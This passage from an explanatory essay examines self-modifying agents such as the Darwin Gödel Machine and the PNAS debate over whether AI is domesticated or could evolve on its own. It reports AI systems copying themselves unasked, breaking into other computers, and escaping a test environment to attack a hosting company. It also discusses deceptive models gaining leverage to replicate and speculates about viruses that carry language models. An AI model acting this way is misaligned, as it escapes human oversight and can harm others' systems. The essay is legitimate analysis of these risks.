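Zhang and colleagues also ran two reduced versions. In one, the first agent made all the changes, so later agents could not use their improved skills to improve themselves further. This version made progress early and then slowed. The other had no archive and always modified the latest agent that could still edit code, so one bad change handicapped every later agent. Both did worse than the full system on both benchmarks.

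The archive helped because the lineage that led to the best agent on SWE-bench twice produced a child that scored lower than its parent, much as the lineage that evolved EQU in Avida first lost half its fitness. Still, the version without an archive is a weak stand-in for a single lineage, because it had to keep bad changes that an engineer would normally undo.

### Newer self-modifying agents

A low-scoring agent may have better descendants than a high-scoring one. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, one of the successors described in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), therefore judges an agent by its clade, which is the agent and all its descendants. For example, an agent that scores 35 percent but whose children score 50 would rank above one that scores 40 percent but whose children score 30. Ferguson and Ofria measured something similar in Avida when they restarted evolution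 from different ancestors. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the designers of the Huxley-Gödel Machine proved that, under certain assumptions, a perfect measure of this kind would be enough to simulate Schmidhuber's original machine. In practice, the system has to estimate the measure.

Hyperagents, from 2026, can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that they brought gains in several domains. Other systems combine evolution with further training. *PACEvolve* (2026) names ThetaEvolve and TTT-Discover as examples, and TTT-Discover adjusts the language model's weights to suit the problem.

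Developers also use the word "evolve" for systems with little or no population. Live-SWE-Agent, for instance, improves its own tools while it works on a task. A single agent that changes itself but has no competing offspring doesn't meet Lewontin's conditions.

*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) calls evolution in AI Darwinian when selection acts among existing variants, and Lamarckian when later systems inherit improvements that earlier ones learned. The naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck thought that animals pass on traits they acquire during life. The Darwin Gödel Machine fits both descriptions, since it selects among variants and each variant passes on improvements that an agent made deliberately.

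### Where the intelligence comes from

A random change to ordinary code usually breaks it, as Stevens found with his BASIC program. The changes a language model makes usually have a reason behind them. In the matrix program, one mutation replaced a standard training method called Adam with AdamW, a variant published years earlier. The model had already learned about AdamW, so it didn't need to rediscover it by trial and error.

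Better models also need fewer attempts. DeepMind's earlier system FunSearch used small models and took millions of samples, whereas AlphaEvolve needs only thousands and works on much longer programs. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) points out that AlphaEvolve's model gets no training on the problem it is given. It relies on the programming and reasoning abilities it had at the start.

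By a rough calculation, selection alone can supply very little of the information in an evolved agent. In each of its 80 rounds, the Darwin Gödel Machine picked a parent from at most 80 agents, a choice that provides at most 6.3 bits. Over the whole run, these choices provided at most about 500 bits, enough to store about 60 letters of text. The test records that each parent studied contained far more information, but only a system that could already read and understand them could benefit. Turing wanted his child machine to receive information in a similar way, because rewards and punishments alone convey so little.

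Informed variation also has a drawback, since a model tends to propose changes it already predicts will work. *LLM as a Tool, Not an Agent* (2026) used a language model to evolve designs for image-recognition networks. When the model did less of the planning, improvement was slower at first but went further in the end, because the search was no longer confined to the kinds of designs the model tended to propose. Blind mutation lacks this bias, so it may still find solutions that an informed search would overlook.

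People also set the goal. External mathematicians suggested most of the open problems on which AlphaEvolve made discoveries, and they advised on how to state them. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts who used AlphaEvolve spent many months working out which constraints and scores would lead it to valid solutions. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the researchers chose the benchmarks and wrote the parent-selection rule, which the agents could not change.

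These systems come close to Turing's plan for a child machine, with a language model doing much of the experimenter's work. They show that selection can be useful to something that is already intelligent. They don't support the claim that software needs selection to become intelligent, because the language model was already capable before any of this selection began.

### Breeders and ecosystems

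AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine are controlled experiments, but AI systems in general may soon become an evolving population, Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry argue in *Evolvable AI*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in April 2026. Müller studies the evolution of viruses, Steels founded an AI laboratory in Brussels, and Szathmáry is a theoretical biologist who helped develop the idea of "major transitions" in evolution, such as the one from single cells to animals and plants. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) puts the number of these transitions so far at seven or eight. Müller and colleagues think evolvable AI could be the next.

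They distinguish two scenarios. In a breeder scenario, people set the standard and control which systems reproduce, as in AlphaEvolve. In an ecosystem scenario, selection arises from an open environment without anyone setting a standard, as in Tierra. These scenarios correspond to extrinsic and intrinsic selection, but they also specify who controls the copying.

Each of the ingredients has some support in what they and their institute have written:

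| Ingredient | Evidence or argument | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Replication | In experiments, AI systems have copied themselves without an explicit request, and some broke into other computers to do so | Lasting populations outside experiments |
| Heredity | Copying is cheap, and a system could pass on improvements it has acquired | Lineages that reproduce without people |
| Variation | Anyone can modify an openly available model or agent | Changes that affect a system's own ability to spread |
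| Selection | Users, hobbyists and competing companies all influence which versions spread | Selection that people don't direct |

Evolution also needs the ingredients to occur together. A system that copies itself exactly produces no variation. Open models have many modified versions, but these usually rely on people to copy them.

Language models could in principle close this gap themselves. Müller and colleagues suggest, according to the South African technology site Stuff, that a model could predict what it needs to survive and replicate, then find suitable code and add it. They compare this to bacteria, which can pick up useful genes from one another. A population of such models would combine informed variation with intrinsic selection, which none of the earlier cases did.

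The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks had gone further in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), arguing that competition among AI developers already meets the conditions for natural selection. AI systems vary, later versions build on earlier ones, and the more accurate, cheap or self-preserving ones tend to replace the others. He applied the same conditions to languages and legal systems. The conditions may well fit those too, but they are then a weak basis for predicting what AI will be like, because a legal system can meet them without developing a survival instinct.

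### Degrees of Darwinian evolution

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied to Hendrycks in *The Selfish Machine* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2025). They accept that AI meets the minimal conditions for natural selection but deny that this tells us much. Their argument uses a framework that Godfrey-Smith developed after his work on Lewontin's conditions.

Godfrey-Smith treats being Darwinian as a matter of degree along several dimensions. These include how reliably offspring resemble their parents, whether small changes have small effects on fitness (which lets improvements accumulate), and how far success depends on an individual's own features instead of on luck or location. A population's scores on these dimensions give its position in what he calls a Darwinian space. Bacteria in broth sit near one corner, with the clearest cases of natural selection. Other populations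 lie further away, including many that technically qualify as Darwinian.

Boudry and Friederich argue that evolution becomes less Darwinian as intelligent agents direct more of it. A forum summary of *The Selfish Machine* calls blind versus guided selection the most important difference between biology and AI. Boudry and Friederich's model for guided selection is domestication. According to an article at Human Progress, an animal is domesticated if people control its reproduction and feral if it regains that control. House cats are only partly domesticated, because most roam freely. Dogs are mostly friendly because people have long refused to breed from those that attack humans.

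By this standard, today's AI systems are domesticated. Companies decide which models to copy and develop, and they generally want obedient and helpful ones. Boudry and Friederich therefore see no reason to expect selection to favour selfish AI, even in a fiercely competitive market. They agree with Hendrycks that selection might favour selfish AI if AI systems began reproducing without human control.

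Godfrey-Smith gives the distinction between natural and artificial selection little weight in biology, because peahens also choose which peacocks breed. But unlike a peahen, a pigeon breeder can plan how the birds should look in ten generations. So Boudry and Friederich have a good reason to add foresight to the framework, at least where someone is exercising it.

### The exchange in PNAS

Müller and colleagues cited the Darwin Gödel Machine as a sign that AI development was "edging closer" to an ecosystem. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that it is still a case of breeding because people set its benchmarks. He is right, since the agents competed only for scores the researchers had chosen, and the researchers' program decided which agents reproduced.

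The disagreement about openly available models is harder to settle. Müller and colleagues say that when many users, hobbyists and competitors can copy and change a model, the result is more like ecology than husbandry. Boudry answers that crops and dogs also had thousands of independent breeders, who often had no plan and favored different traits. That is true, but it weakens the appeal to foresight. If millions of users keep whichever assistant holds their attention, an assistant's success depends on its effect on users, even though nobody has decided that assistants should be hard to stop using. In Godfrey-Smith's terms, this case falls somewhere between domestic breeding and selection in the wild.

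Another objection is that breeders choose animals for traits like milk or fur, which don't affect whether people can control them, while developers select AI for cognitive ability. Boudry points to chess programs, which people have selected for playing strength for decades without making them harder to control. The example shows that ability can increase without a drive for independence, though a chess program has far fewer opportunities to escape control than an agent that writes software.

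PNAS published a shorter version of Boudry's case in July 2026 as a commentary, "Domesticated, not feral". Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered in *Reply to Boudry* that even breeding can go wrong, because breeders of complex AI can test only its outward behaviour and may miss rare but catastrophic failures. They also argued that deceptive systems could gain leverage over people and use it to start replicating. They conceded that the self-copying seen so far is "not yet a consequence of evolution", but said it makes a transition to the ecosystem scenario possible.

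Boudry responds in *What Does AI Want?* that breeders domesticated animals by selecting on outward traits long before they knew anything about genetics. He also denies that language models deceive in the biological sense. A moth with false eyespots leaves more offspring if the disguise works, whereas a deployed model's future doesn't depend on whether it fools anybody. This is a sound point about where deception comes from, but the argument made by Müller and colleagues depends only on its effects. A model that had only learned to imitate deceptive people could still get copied by misleading someone.

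In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, which made Boudry's talk of "total domestication" look too strong. A reader commenting on Boudry's essay wrote that the agents got in through a flaw in the company's data processing, and took the attack as evidence of self-preservation and replication. The attack is evidence that developers can lose control of what agents do, but evolution would also have required the agents to leave modified copies whose differences affected which copies spread.

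The two sides agree on banning the release of self-replicating agents. Müller and colleagues want central control over the reproduction of AI, while Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, ask for measurable limits.

The exchange is mostly about motives and control, and neither side argues that AI must evolve to be intelligent. Müller and colleagues worry about a scenario that reverses the order of events in biology. Training would first produce capable systems, whose abilities would then enable them to replicate and evolve, whereas on Earth selection acted on simple replicators for billions of years before any of them were intelligent.

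### Computer viruses as a test

Computer viruses have replicated outside laboratories for more than forty years. They compete for vulnerable machines, and antivirus software removes the ones it recognises. If replication and competition were enough to produce intelligence in software, viruses should show some sign of it by now. Boudry calls them the closest thing we have to feral AI. *The Selfish Machine* treats them as only a marginal case of Darwinian evolution, because many don't mutate and people designed them.

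Computer viruses lack useful variation that their offspring can inherit. Most copy themselves without error, so selection can act only on the versions that programmers have released. A chance error would usually break a virus anyway, because people wrote it in the kind of code that Ray avoided when he designed Tierra.

Some viruses do change their own code to avoid detection. Typically, a virus scrambles most of itself with a new random key each time it copies itself, so the copies look different but do the same thing. A virus that happens to escape detection therefore doesn't pass on the disguise that saved it. In the Price equation, the selection term for the disguise may be positive, but the transmission term cancels it, just as when the offspring of the better programs all reverted to the old mean.

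Computer viruses have become much more sophisticated because people copy successful ones and improve them. This cumulative process may even count as evolution, but programmers supply the variation and the intelligence. No well-known virus seems to have acquired a major new ability without a programmer's help. That doesn't prove that none could, because nobody has tried to give viruses in the wild a language as tolerant of mutation as Tierra's.

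A language model could take over the programmer's part. A virus that carried one, or could reach one over the internet, could rewrite itself in ways that worked and pass the changes on. It would then meet all of Lewontin's conditions. Selection might favour cleverness in such a virus if it helped the virus find new hosts and avoid detection. But a capable language model takes up gigabytes and needs a powerful computer to run, while an ordinary virus can fit in a few kilobytes and run almost anywhere. Unless the model helped the virus make enough extra copies to offset this disadvantage, descendants that had lost the model would spread faster, much as shorter programs did in Tierra.
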